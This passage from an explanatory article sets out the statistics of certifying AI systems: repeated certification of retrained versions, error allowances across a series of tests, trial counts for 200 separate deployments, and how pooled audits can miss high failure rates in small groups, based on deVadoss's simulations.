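If a certificate covers only one configuration, a vendor that retrains its tool every week needs 52 certificates a year. Holding every version to the same limit prevents bio-creep, in which small losses from one version to the next add up, from lowering performance below that limit. But each test is another chance to certify a bad version by luck.

deVadoss simulated 24 successive certifications with 400 trials each and a 5 per cent limit on failures. About 30 per cent of the versions were unacceptable, with failure rates exactly at the limit.

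| Permitted chance of a false certificate | Acceptable versions certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent for every test | 94% | 23% |
| Half as much for each new test | 21% | 1% |
| An allowance that grows with each certificate | 92% | 34% |

Halving the allowance soon makes the test so strict that almost nothing passes. The growing allowance avoids this and limits the proportion of certificates that are false, which deVadoss considers arguably the figure that matters to a regulator. In this simulation the growing allowance did slightly worse than the plain 5 per cent rule, though the plain rule offers no guarantee over a long series. deVadoss does not choose which error to control, treating that as a policy judgement. All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulations, so the cost of such a scheme for a real product is unknown.

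#### Why 200 deployments need 59,800

A vendor with a different model for each of 200 customers would need 200 × 299 = 59,800 trials to test each model separately. Even then, the 95 per cent confidence applies to each deployment individually. If all 200 had failure rates of exactly 1 per cent, about 10 would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident in all 200 results together, the auditor could divide the 5 per cent risk equally among them. Each deployment would then need 826 trials, for a total of 165,200.

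The test would also reject many good systems. A deployment that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. If all 200 deployments had that failure rate, about 52 would not pass.

Software that can check its own test results might run 59,800 trials in hours. The same number would take much longer for a hospital model if each trial requires a patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

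#### When deployments can share trials

Pooling is easy to justify if all 200 customers run the same model, with the same settings, on similar cases. Each trial is then evidence about all of them, so 299 trials are enough in total.

If the models differ, 299 cases drawn at random from all the deployments establish only the average failure rate. If one of 200 deployments failed 20 per cent of the time and the rest never failed, the average would be 0.1 per cent, assuming each handled the same number of cases. A biased model can go undetected in New York's pooled impact ratios for the same reason.

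A pooled audit can miss a high failure rate in a small group, even with a larger sample. In one of deVadoss's examples, the limit on the failure rate is 5 per cent. The system fails in 15 per cent of cases for a group that makes up 1 per cent of all cases, and in 2 per cent for everyone else. It has an 85 per cent chance of passing an audit of 400 cases and is almost certain to pass one of 1,600. An auditor who sampled every group in proportion to its size would need about 31,200 cases to give the small group its own guarantee.

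The vendor could justify some pooling with evidence that its deployments do not vary much. Suppose an auditor picks 51 of the 200 deployments at random and tests each separately, which takes 15,249 trials. If all 51 are acceptable, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 10 of the 200 are unacceptable, ignoring the small chance that an individual test is wrong. This conclusion holds only if the deployments are chosen at random, and it does not extend to models the vendor later produces with different code or data.

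It also doesn't identify which deployments, if any, are bad. The other 149 customers could each run a shorter test, since 59 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.
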